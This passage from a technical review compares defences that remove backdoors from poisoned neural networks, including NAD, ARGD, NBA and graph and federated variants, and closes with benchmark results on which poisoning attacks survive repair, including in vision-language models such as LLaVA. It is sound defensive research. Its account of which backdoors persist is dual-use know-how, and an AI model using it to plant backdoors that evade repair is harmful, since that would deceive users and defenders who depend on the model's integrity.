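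ARGD's margin over NAD is small in absolute terms. The abstract reports a reduction in ASR of up to 94.85%, which is the relative drop on Blend from 2.33% to 0.12%, or 2.21 points. On a CIFAR-10 test set with 9,000 images from outside the target class, the network would assign about 11 triggered images to that class after ARGD, compared with about 210 after NAD. A clean network of similar accuracy would make about as many of these errors as the NAD-repaired network through ordinary mistakes. ARGD's rate is far lower than that, which is harmless but isn't evidence that it removed a backdoor that NAD had left. The reported accuracy gain of 3.23% is also relative, and corresponds to 2.57 points on Trojan.

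SIG accounts for half of ARGD's average advantage over NAD. In these experiments, NAD did worse than fine-tuning only on SIG, with an ASR of 11.78%, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments NAD did best on SIG, with an ASR of 2.52%. Without SIG, the average ASRs are 4.49% for NAD and 2.53% for ARGD. On BadNets, Trojan and Refool, the two methods differ by between 0.9 and 1.5 points, and Li and colleagues' own results for NAD on BadNets varied by about one point from table to table. The tables don't report variation between runs, so ARGD's consistent advantage across six attacks is better evidence for it than the size of any one difference.

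ARGD also converged sooner, reaching a low ASR by the fifth epoch, while NAD and fine-tuning took until the sixth or seventh. This saves little time, since the whole repair lasts ten epochs on 2,500 images.

### What each loss contributes

In an ablation, Xia and colleagues added the losses one after another and averaged over the six attacks:

| Losses | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.29% | 79.31% |
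| With node loss | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| With node and edge losses | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| With node, edge and embedding losses | 2.41% | 80.38% |

The edge loss lowers the ASR by 2.67 points, more than four times as much as either of the other terms. At face value, this supports the objection to NAD, since relations between depths lowered the ASR more than the maps themselves did.

The second row's values are identical to the NAD averages in the main comparison, and Xia and colleagues treat NAD as ARGD with only the node loss. They also say they ran NAD with the settings from its own paper, which would include a large β, whereas ARGD's node loss has no such weight. If the row comes from that run, moving to the third row both adds the edge loss and changes how strongly the student follows the teacher's maps, so part of the 2.67 points could come from the second change.

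Another limit is that the losses were added in only one order. No run uses the edge loss without the node loss, or the embedding loss without the edge loss, so the table cannot show whether the embedding loss would have been just as useful if added second. Runs with the node loss alone, at several strengths, would be the most informative addition, because they would test whether ARGD improves on a well-tuned NAD.

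Other experiments offer only weak support for relations between depths. Ying and Wu's method, which matches products of channel activations, has a separate term for how those products change from one layer to the next. Used alone, this term left an ASR of 3.08%, compared with 3.41% for the products within each layer (2.55% in another of their tables). Using both terms gave 3.86%, slightly worse than either alone.

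Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, attached extra classifiers to the shallower layers of the backdoored network and trained the attention maps there to resemble the map from the deepest layer. This pushes the differences between depths towards zero, whereas ARGD preserves the teacher's differences. The method cut the average ASR from nearly 100% to 4.49%. The extra classifiers may account for much of that reduction, but the result suggests that a repair doesn't need to reproduce a teacher's pattern of relations between depths.

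### Small clean sets and other teachers

ARGD's advantage over NAD looks largest when clean data is scarce. Each cell gives the average ASR over the six attacks, followed by the average clean accuracy:

| Clean data | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.78% / 76.04% | 6.38% / 64.06% | 3.58% / 76.57% |
| 5% | 6.29% / 79.31% | 5.70% / 79.04% | 2.41% / 80.38% |
| 10% | 6.66% / 80.75% | 5.18% / 80.69% | 3.01% / 81.21% |
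| 20% | 4.38% / 82.17% | 3.91% / 82.31% | 2.64% / 82.52% |

With 500 images, ARGD's accuracy is 12.5 points higher than NAD's but only half a point higher than plain fine-tuning's, so most of the gap is due to NAD's poor result. ARGD's improvement in ASR is more convincing, at 4.2 points lower than fine-tuning's. As Xia and colleagues stress, ARGD with 1% clean data has a lower ASR than the other methods with 20%. However, its ASR is only a third of a point lower than NAD's, and its accuracy is nearly six points lower.

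In Li and colleagues' tests at 1%, NAD lost 4.69 points of accuracy and left an average ASR of 35.93%. In this re-run, it lost 17.6 points and left an ASR of 6.38%. A larger β would shift the results in this direction, lowering both accuracy and ASR, and Li and colleagues' published settings do not determine its value.

The tests with different teachers point the same way. These used the CL attack and teachers trained on the 5% clean set, whose low accuracy suggests that they started from scratch. Each result again gives ASR and clean accuracy:

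| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-1 | 62.31% | 5.96% / 60.46% | 4.55% / 70.78% |
| WRN-16-1 | 67.51% | 6.16% / 64.76% | 4.84% / 74.02% |
| WRN-16-2 | 68.93% | 7.98% / 66.63% | 5.46% / 76.11% |
| WRN-40-2 | 69.01% | 8.08% / 67.15% | 4.92% / 76.45% |

All four of NAD's students were two or three points less accurate than their teachers. When Li and colleagues ran a similar test on BadNets, every student finished 13 to 16 points above its teacher. A student that falls to the level of a poor teacher is probably matching the teacher's attention maps too closely, which a smaller β would correct. ARGD's students finished 6 to 9 points above their teachers, so its unweighted losses seem to constrain the student less. This helps a defender who cannot tune β, but it does not show that the relation graph is responsible for the improvement.

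Some of the difference in ASR in this table also comes from ordinary misclassification. With the WRN-16-1 teacher, NAD's student misclassifies so many images that it would have an ASR of about 3.9% even without a backdoor, and ARGD's would have about 2.9%. Subtracting these leaves nearly equal amounts, 2.2 points for NAD and 1.9 for ARGD. With the wider teachers, ARGD's ASR is still about 1.5 to 2 points lower after this subtraction.

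### Backdoors that fine-tuning had already removed

The 6.29% ASR after fine-tuning alone is the most important number for judging these results. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning left an ASR of 37.36% with the same network architecture and the same share of clean data. Because fine-tuning worked so much better here, little of the backdoor remained for an attention loss to remove, and NAD lowered the ASR by only 0.6 percentage points more than fine-tuning did, compared with 30 in Li and colleagues' experiments.

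One likely cause is the amount of poisoning, since backdoors from heavily poisoned data tend to be easier to remove by fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 20% for every attack except Refool, which had 8%. The 20% rate is twice what Li and colleagues used for BadNets and Blend, and four times what they used for Trojan.

The 20% can't be a share of the whole training set for the clean-label attacks CL and SIG, because their target class makes up only 10% of CIFAR-10. It may be a share of the target class, which would mean the attacker altered 2% of the data. That could explain why the CL backdoor worked only 45.94% of the time before any repair, though the SIG backdoor worked 99.98% of the time. Reducing a backdoor that already fails more than half the time is an easy test, and the experiments with different teachers all used the CL network.

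Poisoning rates cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ying and Wu used the same rates as Li and colleagues, on the same architecture with 5% clean data, and their fine-tuning results are close to those in the ARGD paper:

| ASR after fine-tuning | Li and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Ying and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18% | 4.56% | 6.46% |
| Trojan | 71.76% | 3.57% | 5.61% |
| Blend | 36.60% | 3.08% | 5.23% |
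| CL | 75.08% | 11.42% | 7.32% |
| SIG | 9.18% | 9.12% | 11.29% |
| Refool | 14.38% | 5.96% | 8.78% |
| **Average** | 37.36% | 6.29% | 7.45% |

The results differ most strikingly for Trojan. At the same 5% poisoning rate, fine-tuning left an ASR of 71.76% in one study and 5.61% in another. Differences in how each group built the trigger, trained the backdoored network or augmented the images could all contribute to this gap.

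Most of the developers of ARGD also worked on a later repair method, presented in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022). Its experiments again used WRN-16-1 and 5% clean data, with poisoning rates of 10% and 8%. Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 21.5% after fine-tuning and 5.7% after NAD. More than three quarters of that gap came from SIG, where the ASR was 68.17% after fine-tuning and 6.81% after NAD. The CL backdoor had an ASR of 95.47% before repair, so the weak CL backdoor in the ARGD experiments was not typical of the attack. The paper compared the new method with NAD and three other defences, but not with ARGD.

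### Independent tests

Ying and Wu provide a re-test of ARGD by a separate group. They compared it with NAD and fine-tuning on the six attacks, all of which had an ASR above 96% before repair:

| ASR after repair | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.46% | 3.55% | 1.81% |
| Trojan | 5.61% | 3.26% | 2.33% |
| Blend | 5.23% | 2.77% | 1.16% |
| CL | 7.32% | 8.55% | 5.13% |
| SIG | 11.29% | 5.69% | 2.14% |
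| Refool | 8.78% | 4.27% | 4.05% |
| **Average ASR** | 7.45% | 4.68% | 2.77% |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 80.07% | 80.17% | 80.28% |

ARGD again has a lower ASR than NAD on all six attacks, by 1.9 points on average. These results partly resolve the doubt about CL, because ARGD reduced that attack's ASR from 98.15% to 5.13%. They also make the high poisoning rates less of a concern, since ARGD did about as well at the rates Li and colleagues used.

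ARGD's advantage over NAD in accuracy shrinks from 1.34 points in the original experiments to 0.11, and on BadNets its accuracy was slightly below NAD's. Ying and Wu had no reason to favour ARGD, since they were promoting their own method, which had an average ASR of 1.52%. They also report that ARGD did better than their method with 1% clean data, which supports the original finding that ARGD works well with very small clean sets.

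Neither group tested ARGD on a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The highest ASR after fine-tuning was 11.42% in the original experiments and 11.29% in the re-test, so the teachers were probably almost clean in every case. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that covers NAD but not ARGD, says it is unclear whether NAD works when fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor. This doubt applies even more to ARGD, because all three of its losses use the fine-tuned teacher as the target. If the teacher still has the backdoor, matching its attention maps and their relations more closely could preserve more of the backdoor in the student.

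Such cases are common on larger networks. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning with 5% clean data left an average ASR of 60.62%, and NAD lowered it only to 49.49%. They left ARGD out of that comparison, and both sets of ARGD results come from small Wide ResNets.

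## Versions for other internal signals and other kinds of network

Neural behavior alignment (NBA), which Ying and Wu published in 2023, keeps NAD's fine-tuned teacher and backdoored student but matches a different summary of their activations. It also gives the student images altered to partly imitate triggered ones, which NAD does not do. Later methods change the teacher or use attention maps in graph networks. Two 2026 studies test NAD on vision-language models, which are built from transformers.

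### Matching channels instead of positions

Write a layer's activations as a matrix $F$ with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. NBA computes the Gram matrix

$$G = FF^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk},$$

in which an entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are active in the same places. NAD's squared map is the diagonal of the opposite product, $F^\top F$. NAD therefore keeps the location of the activity and loses track of which channels produced it, while NBA keeps the channels and loses the location.

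A Gram matrix is also much larger than NAD's attention map. In the last residual group of WRN-16-1, the attention map has 64 values per image, whereas the 64×64 Gram matrix has 2,080 distinct entries. Because the teacher's and student's Gram matrices must be the same size, NBA cannot use the wider teachers that NAD allows.

NBA's main loss is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and student's Gram matrices. A second loss compares how much the matrix changes from one layer to the next, and a third is ordinary knowledge distillation on the outputs, softened with a temperature of 5. Ying and Wu weight these three losses by 2, 2 and 0.1 and add the classification loss. The groups of WRN-16-1 have 16, 32 and 64 channels, so the formula for the layer-to-layer change subtracts matrices of different sizes, and it includes no step to resize them.

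The choice of loss made little difference to the ASR, which was 3.40% with softened outputs alone, almost the same with Gram matrices alone, and 2.55% with all three losses together. (Another table in the paper gives 2.55% for Gram matrices alone, but that row is identical to the result for all three losses and seems mislabeled.) Softened outputs involve no internal layers, so matching internal signals was not essential for lowering the ASR here. It did help clean accuracy, which was 83.38% with Gram matrices and 79.37% with softened outputs.

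The bigger difference from NAD is in the training images. For each clean image $x$, NBA searches for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the student misclassify it. Because a backdoor gives the student a shortcut to the target class, some searches find a perturbation that leads to that class and activates the network much as the trigger does. The student then processes $x + \delta$ while the teacher processes the original $x$, and minimizing the three losses brings the student's response closer to the teacher's. This can affect backdoor neurons that are inactive on clean images.

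| Images the student sees during matching | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.55% | 83.91% |
| Perturbed | 0.53% | 77.24% |
| Clean and perturbed (NBA) | 1.52% | 81.14% |
| Clean and triggered | 1.38% | 80.89% |

Perturbed images did nearly as well as images with the real trigger, which a defender doesn't have. But matching on clean images had left little for them to remove. It had already brought the ASR within a point of the roughly 1.8% that a clean network with 83.91% accuracy would have from ordinary mistakes. Adding perturbed images also lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

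The comparison with NAD has the same limit. NBA's average ASR over six attacks was 3.2 points lower than NAD's, but more than a third of that difference came from the CL attack, where NBA's ASR was 1.71% and NAD's was 8.55%. Fine-tuning alone had already removed most of these backdoors, and perturbed images would probably matter most against a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

### Teachers that still have the backdoor

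*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) starts with two backdoored networks and has them learn from each other. Unlike NAD's defender, the defender here has the poisoned training data and controls training. The defender first trains a network normally on that data. A second network then learns from the first one's predicted probabilities for every class except the labelled one. This helps because a backdoored network that classifies a dog image with the trigger as a truck usually still ranks "dog" second. On CIFAR-10, the second network's average ASR was 78%, compared with 94% for the first.

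The two networks then train together on the clean set. The second network, the student, learns to match the softened outputs of the first, the teacher, while the teacher learns to match the student's full activations at every intermediate layer. This feature matching runs in the opposite direction from NAD's and affects the student only indirectly, by improving the teacher.

On ResNet-18 networks with 5% clean data, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 3.30% after NT-ML and 11.97% after NAD. On GTSRB it was 3.79% after NT-ML and 25.06% after NAD. On CIFAR-100, NAD's ASR was half a point lower, but NT-ML's accuracy was 5.5 points higher. The CL attack accounts for more than four fifths of the gap on CIFAR-10. On that attack, training the second network had already cut the ASR from 99.97% to 45.89% before the defender used any clean images for repair. Much of the gain therefore comes from having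 the training data.

SAGE, a 2023 method that Huo and Wolter describe as building on NAD, needs no second network. It trains the attention maps of a network's deep layers to resemble those of its shallow layers, on the assumption that deep layers pick up fine details such as a trigger. *From Toxic to Trustworthy* instead trains the shallow layers' maps to resemble the deepest layer's map.

### Attention maps on graphs

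NAD needs the height and width of a convolutional layer only to line up the teacher's values with the student's. A graph neural network has no such grid. Its input might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every node using the lists of its neighbours. GraphNAD, the method in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, computes one attention value per node:

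$$\mathcal{A}^p(F^l) = \frac{D}{\max(D)} \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^p .$$

Here $D$ is the node's degree, or number of links, and the sum runs over the $C$ channels as in NAD. If three nodes have 4, 2 and 1 links, and their squared activations add up to 1, 2 and 4 respectively, all three get the same attention value. A node with many links and weak activity can therefore count as much as one with few links and strong activity. Dividing by the largest degree doesn't affect the comparison between maps, because GraphNAD first scales each map to length 1.

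The attention loss is then the same as NAD's, with nodes in place of positions. A second loss covers relations between layers. For each pair of layers, GraphNAD subtracts one layer's full activations from the other's and scales the difference to length 1. It compares the teacher's result with the student's using a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the values onto many directions, sorts them along each one and measures how far apart the sorted lists are. The student therefore has to match the teacher's distribution of values, but not its value at each node. GraphNAD's relations are more detailed than ARGD's, which reduce each pair of layers to a single distance between attention maps.

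The experiments covered three attacks on four datasets with 3% clean data. Repair reduced the ASR from between 43% and 100% to at most 3.48%, and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 5.7 points. When the clean data came from a different chemical dataset, the ASR reached 18.04% in one test, and clean accuracy fell from 98.21% to 81.18% in another.

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* compares GraphNAD with three other defences but not with NAD. Its closest comparison is a preliminary test in which the student matched the teacher's unprocessed activations. With 5% clean data from PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, this left an ASR of 41.08%, only slightly below the 42.45% after fine-tuning. GraphNAD reduced the ASR of the same attack to 1.49% with 3% clean data. The finding that plain distillation needs 15% clean data to bring the ASR below 25% holds for only one of the three architectures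 in the preliminary test. On another, the ASR was still 59.21% with 20% clean data.

The ASRs on PROTEINS are oddly low. The dataset has two classes, so every mistake on a non-target graph counts as a success for the attacker. A clean network with GraphNAD's accuracy of 72.61% would have an ASR of about 27% if its mistakes fell evenly on both classes. An ASR of 1.49% matches one triggered graph out of 67. Either the repaired network avoids the target class when the trigger is present, or it makes most of its mistakes on graphs that belong to the target class. Accuracy for each class would distinguish these two explanations.

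### Several clients as teachers

In federated learning, clients train copies of a shared model, and the server usually averages those copies each round to update it. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in the shared model through the copy it trains. *MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the averaged model on the server after each round, using 5% clean data. The averaged model is the student, and all the client models from that round, including any malicious ones, are teachers.

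MULTIKD sums squared activations at each node, without GraphNAD's degree weighting. It then subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, where NAD divides by the length. The attention loss averages the squared distances from the student's map $s$ to the maps $t_1, \dots, t_K$ of the $K$ teachers. With $\bar t$ as the average of the teachers' maps,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|s - t_i\|_2^2 = \|s - \bar t\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|t_i - \bar t\|_2^2 .$$

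The last term does not depend on the student, so using several teachers has the same effect on training as using one teacher with the average map. Five clients took part in each round of the experiments, so each malicious client supplied a fifth of the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does little harm because backdoored models behave normally on clean inputs.

MULTIKD's second loss encourages consistency between layers. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of attention maps within a network and penalises squared differences between the student's similarities and each teacher's. This resembles ARGD's edge loss, but the maps need no resizing because every layer has the same nodes.

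Across four attacks and four datasets, MULTIKD left ASRs between 0.11% and 8.60%. Its advantage was clearest against an attack with adaptive triggers on AIDS, a dataset of molecules, where it left an ASR of 3.57%. The four competing defences, which did not include NAD, left ASRs between 65% and 95%. When the clients' data came from different distributions, MULTIKD kept the ASR below 10%, but accuracy fell by up to 6.3 points.

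Both graph papers tested their losses separately, and the version with attention maps alone is the closest either comes to NAD:

| ASR after repair | GraphNAD | MULTIKD, NCI1 | MULTIKD, PROTEINS | MULTIKD, DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps only | 3.61% | 25.62% | 42.62% | 34.57% |
| Relations between layers only | 10.31% | 17.70% | 14.12% | 15.26% |
| Both | 0.62% | 1.85% | 0.54% | 6.84% |

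Combining the losses worked best every time, which supports ARGD's central idea better than the image experiments did. The two methods differ in which loss helps more. MULTIKD's result with maps alone may be weak because of its teachers. The student is the average of the client models, so its maps probably start close to the average map it has to match, and no teacher has been fine-tuned on the server's clean data.

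### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder, usually a transformer, turns patches of the image into lists of numbers called tokens. A small projector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model, also a transformer, generates the answer.

In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) backdoored the model LLaVA-1.6 to ignore the main image and describe a small picture pasted into the corner. They note that NAD's attention maps come from convolutional channels and do not transfer directly to the language model, so they applied NAD to the vision encoder. The ASR fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, while the score on GQA, a visual question-answering test, fell from 60.45 to 57.17.

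This test provides little evidence about NAD, because Lin and colleagues had frozen the encoder during poisoning and trained only the language part. NAD therefore repaired a component that the attack had not changed. A clean model also described the pasted picture in 43.33% of cases because the picture was visible, so even a perfect repair would not bring the ASR near zero. Lin and colleagues do not report the loss weight, the choice of layers or a result for fine-tuning alone in their account of the test.

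Attention distillation can also be applied without a grid. Teacher and student process the same tokens in the same order, so a defender can sum squared activations at each token, much as GraphNAD does at each node. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this inside the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, at the image tokens in three of its 32 layers, with a loss weight of 5,000. The attacker and the defender both trained only the projector, and the defender used 1,000 clean images.

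| ASR after repair | No repair | Fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.87% | 0% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 99.48% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet | 99.09% | 0% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 99.87% | 4.17% | 4.56% |
| VLOOD | 99.61% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| StripWake | 99.74% | 67.06% | 70.57% |

NAD removed almost all of the first six backdoors, so it can work on a vision-language model when the defender trains the part that holds the backdoor. But fine-tuning without the attention loss did just as well. The clean set was one-sixth the size of the attacker's training set, far more than NAD's usual 5%, which may have made fine-tuning unusually effective.

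StripWake, the paper's own attack, activates only when the system discards most image tokens to save computation, so repairing the model on complete images gives little signal about the attack. When the defender also discarded tokens during repair, the attack success rate was 53.26% after fine-tuning and 72.92% after NAD, so adding the attention loss made the result worse.

A more informative test would plant the backdoor in different parts of the model and compare NAD with fine-tuning on each. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) varies the backdoor's location in this way, but tests a repair that edits weights instead of matching features. The attacker trains the projector alone, the projector and encoder together, or the full model, and the repair remains effective in all three cases.

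## Which standard poisoning attacks defeat it in independent benchmarks

NAD's developers reported its best results. They chose β separately for each attack and tested small networks. Two larger comparisons, by groups not involved in developing NAD or ARGD, used fixed settings and mostly bigger networks. In both, some ordinary poisoning attacks still worked after NAD.

BackdoorBench is one of these benchmarks. For its first edition, in 2022, Wu and colleagues tested nine defences against eight attacks at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and five convolutional networks. This gave 8,000 results, including those for undefended networks. In 2024, Wu and colleagues extended the benchmark to 12 attacks and 16 defences, with the same poisoning rates and datasets but four networks, one of them a vision transformer. They report 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, about three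 quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations.

In the more recent test, from November 2025, Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a single computed pattern that pushes many different images towards the target class. The test covered four architectures and three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. All of the more than 3,000 experiments used the default settings in each defence's official code.

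The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench is out of date as a survey of defences, but NAD has not changed, and the edition's supplement lists NAD's results for each attack. The 2025 study better shows how NAD compares with newer methods and how it performs on larger datasets. Neither benchmark tests ARGD. Wu and colleagues describe it as related work in a January 2024 version of their paper but did not implement it.

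### Results by attack on CIFAR-10

The attacks in BackdoorBench include LF (the low-frequency attack), SSBA and Input-aware. SSBA uses a trained network to hide a string of text in each image, so the pixel changes differ from one image to the next. Input-aware trains a generator alongside the classifier to produce a different trigger for every image.

The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning and 5% clean data:

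| Attack | ASR, no repair | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | Clean accuracy, no repair | Clean accuracy, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74% | 4.49% | 4.73% | 92.64% | 91.03% |
| Blended | 99.61% | 98.78% | 99.06% | 93.67% | 93.10% |
| CL | 99.50% | 96.34% | 97.62% | 93.29% | 92.74% |
| SIG | 97.09% | 96.42% | 96.98% | 93.64% | 92.49% |
| LF | 98.03% | 93.62% | 94.23% | 93.35% | 92.98% |
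| SSBA | 94.91% | 87.46% | 88.63% | 93.27% | 92.49% |
| Input-aware | 90.20% | 89.34% | 97.12% | 91.52% | 93.07% |
| WaNet | 85.50% | 31.32% | 50.40% | 91.76% | 93.31% |
| **Average** | 94.20% | 74.72% | 78.60% | 92.89% | 92.65% |

NAD removed the BadNets backdoor and weakened WaNet. The other six attacks still had an attack success rate above 88%, and NAD reduced the rate by less than two percentage points each for Blended, CL and SIG.

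The Input-aware attack became stronger after the repair. At lower poisoning rates, NAD also raised its attack success rate (ASR), from 79.18% to 85.13% and from 56.06% to 79.54%. Clean accuracy rose in all three cases as well, so the networks may not have been fully trained when the attacker stopped, and the repair may have continued that training.

Fine-tuning alone left a lower ASR than NAD on all eight attacks. Most of the differences are around one point, but they are 8 points on Input-aware and 19 on WaNet. This may be because of the teacher's short training. The fine-tuning baseline and NAD's student both ran for 100 epochs, but the attention loss pulled the student towards a teacher that was fine-tuned for only 10 epochs and had probably retained more of the backdoor.

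These backdoors can be removed with so little data. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which deletes the neurons whose behaviour changes most under small changes to their weights, reduced the average ASR to 3.0% on the same networks. It also reduced average clean accuracy to 87.3%, more than five points below NAD's. Wu and colleagues had set ANP to accept a relative accuracy loss of up to 10%, while NAD had no comparable allowance.

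The results differ most from NAD's original ones on Blended, where Li and colleagues reported an ASR of 4.04%. Differences in the trigger or the network could have contributed to the gap. Li and colleagues used a random-noise trigger and the much smaller WRN-16-1, while Wu and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon at 20% opacity and used a network with an accuracy of nearly 94%.

The 2024 edition has a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate. With both changes written as fractions, it is

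$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in ASR and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. By this formula, the results in the table give NAD 0.91 on BadNets and 0.50 on Blended. Wu and colleagues found that Blended kept the score low on all four datasets under most defences, so it is a hard case for other methods too. They also found that most defences scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three easier datasets.

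### Why more poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove

At 10% poisoning, the picture for several attacks is completely different. The table shows the ASR after NAD at four poisoning rates, again for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.67% | 8.33% | 4.73% | 2.14% |
| Blended | 91.97% | 92.07% | 99.06% | 97.69% |
| CL | 12.67% | 87.16% | 97.62% | 11.28% |
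| SIG | 81.64% | 83.20% | 96.98% | 10.66% |
| LF | 71.56% | 84.43% | 94.23% | 47.83% |
| SSBA | 30.91% | 67.03% | 88.63% | 77.40% |
| Input-aware | 79.54% | 85.13% | 97.12% | 1.68% |
| WaNet | 0.89% | 0.78% | 50.40% | 22.98% |
| **Average after NAD** | 47.11% | 63.52% | 78.60% | 33.96% |
| **Average before repair** | 51.54% | 74.42% | 94.20% | 97.28% |

The average ASR after NAD rises with the poisoning rate up to 5%, then falls by more than half at 10%. It rises at first because the attacks themselves are weak at low rates. At 0.5% poisoning, WaNet had an ASR of only 1.12% before any repair, and CL had 18.61%. NAD lowered the average ASR by 4 points at 0.5% poisoning, 11 at 1%, 16 at 5% and 63 at 10%.

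Only Blended and SSBA, with ASRs of 97.69% and 77.40%, clearly defeat NAD at every poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. SIG and CL defeat it at 1% and 5% but not at 10%. LF falls between these two groups, with about half of its triggered images still classified as the target class at 10%. Wei and colleagues report figures for NAD and fine-tuning on Blended and LF that match BackdoorBench's to two decimal places, so they probably reused those results rather than measuring them again.

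Wu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall for other defences that fine-tune on clean data, and they suggest that it depends on how well the network already fits the clean set. In their example, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean set correctly before repair at 5% poisoning, but only 92% at 10%. Under this explanation, fine-tuning hardly changes the weights at 5% because there are few mistakes to correct, while the larger changes at 10% disrupt the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument about small residuals. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the neurons' response to triggered images much more at 10% than at 5%.

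The same reasoning can explain why NAD's attention loss adds so little. If fine-tuning barely changes the teacher, its attention maps stay close to those of the original backdoored network. The student starts as that same network, so its maps already closely match the teacher's. The attention loss is then close to zero, and even a large β has little to multiply.

Wu and colleagues took the clean set from the training data, which may have made this problem worse. The network's accuracy is 99% on the clean set and 93% on test images, so it had probably already trained on many of the clean images. A defender who collected new images would start with a larger loss and might repair the network more effectively.

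However, the 99% and 92% come from the CL attack, which is a special case. At a 10% poisoning rate, a clean-label attacker has to alter all 5,000 images in the target class, so the network never trains on an ordinary image of that class. This alone could account for the drop to 92%. If the network still got 99% of the other nine classes right, it would need to get about 29% of the target class right:

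$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 29\% \approx 92\%.$$

Test accuracy before any repair points to the same cause. It was about nine points lower at 10% poisoning than at 5% for CL and SIG, but at most 1.3 points lower for the other six attacks, which can spread their poisoned images over all classes. Yet NAD's result against Input-aware improved from 97.12% to 1.68%, and its result against LF from 94.23% to 47.83%. A poorer fit to clean images can hardly explain improvements that large when test accuracy barely changed.

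A model's poor fit to the clean set may help make a backdoor removable, but it is not enough. On VGG-19 with SIG at 10% poisoning, clean accuracy before repair was only 81.69%, which left plenty to correct. NAD raised it to 86.01%, but the ASR stayed at 99.18%.

Poisoning rates also matter when interpreting the original NAD results. Li and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 8% for CL and SIG. In BackdoorBench, both attacks are much easier to remove at a similar rate, 10%, than at 5%. Attackers have good reason to use lower rates, since fewer altered images are harder to notice.

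A network with a low ASR can still misclassify many triggered images. BackdoorBench measures this with robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. After NAD at 10% poisoning, robust accuracy was 88.71% for BadNets but only 59.57% for CL and 64.20% for SIG, although clean accuracy was around 90% for all three. The networks therefore assigned about a quarter to a third of the triggered CL and SIG images to a wrong class other than the target.

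### Other convolutional networks

NAD's success depends as much on the network as on the attack. The table shows the ASR before and after NAD for four networks from the 2022 edition, trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. It leaves out EfficientNet-B3 because several attacks failed to plant a working backdoor in it.

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV3-Large |
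|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7% → 4.7% | 94.4% → 74.5% | 79.9% → 18.3% | 90.0% → 27.4% |
| Blended | 99.6% → 99.1% | 98.0% → 92.7% | 96.6% → 84.8% | 97.3% → 39.4% |
| CL | 99.5% → 97.6% | 43.1% → 9.6% | 13.7% → 6.8% | 95.9% → 19.5% |
| SIG | 97.1% → 97.0% | 96.8% → 91.3% | 95.2% → 93.0% | 96.2% → 1.9% |
| SSBA | 94.9% → 88.6% | 81.2% → 43.9% | 60.3% → 24.7% | 69.6% → 5.9% |
| Average fall in ASR | 18.6 points | 20.3 points | 23.6 points | 71.0 points |
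| Average fall in clean accuracy | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |

The defense removes the SIG backdoor from MobileNetV3-Large but leaves it almost intact on the other three networks. BadNets is usually the easiest attack to remove, but it still has an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.5% on VGG-19. Blended is the only attack that keeps an ASR above 30% on all four networks.

The last two rows show that networks that lost more clean accuracy also had larger drops in ASR. This fits the idea that NAD works largely by disturbing the network's weights, and that PreAct-ResNet18 changed too little under these settings to affect most backdoors. But four networks are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

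On MobileNetV3-Large, where NAD worked best, fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 13.4% on these five attacks, compared with 18.8% for NAD, but reduced accuracy by about one point more than NAD did.

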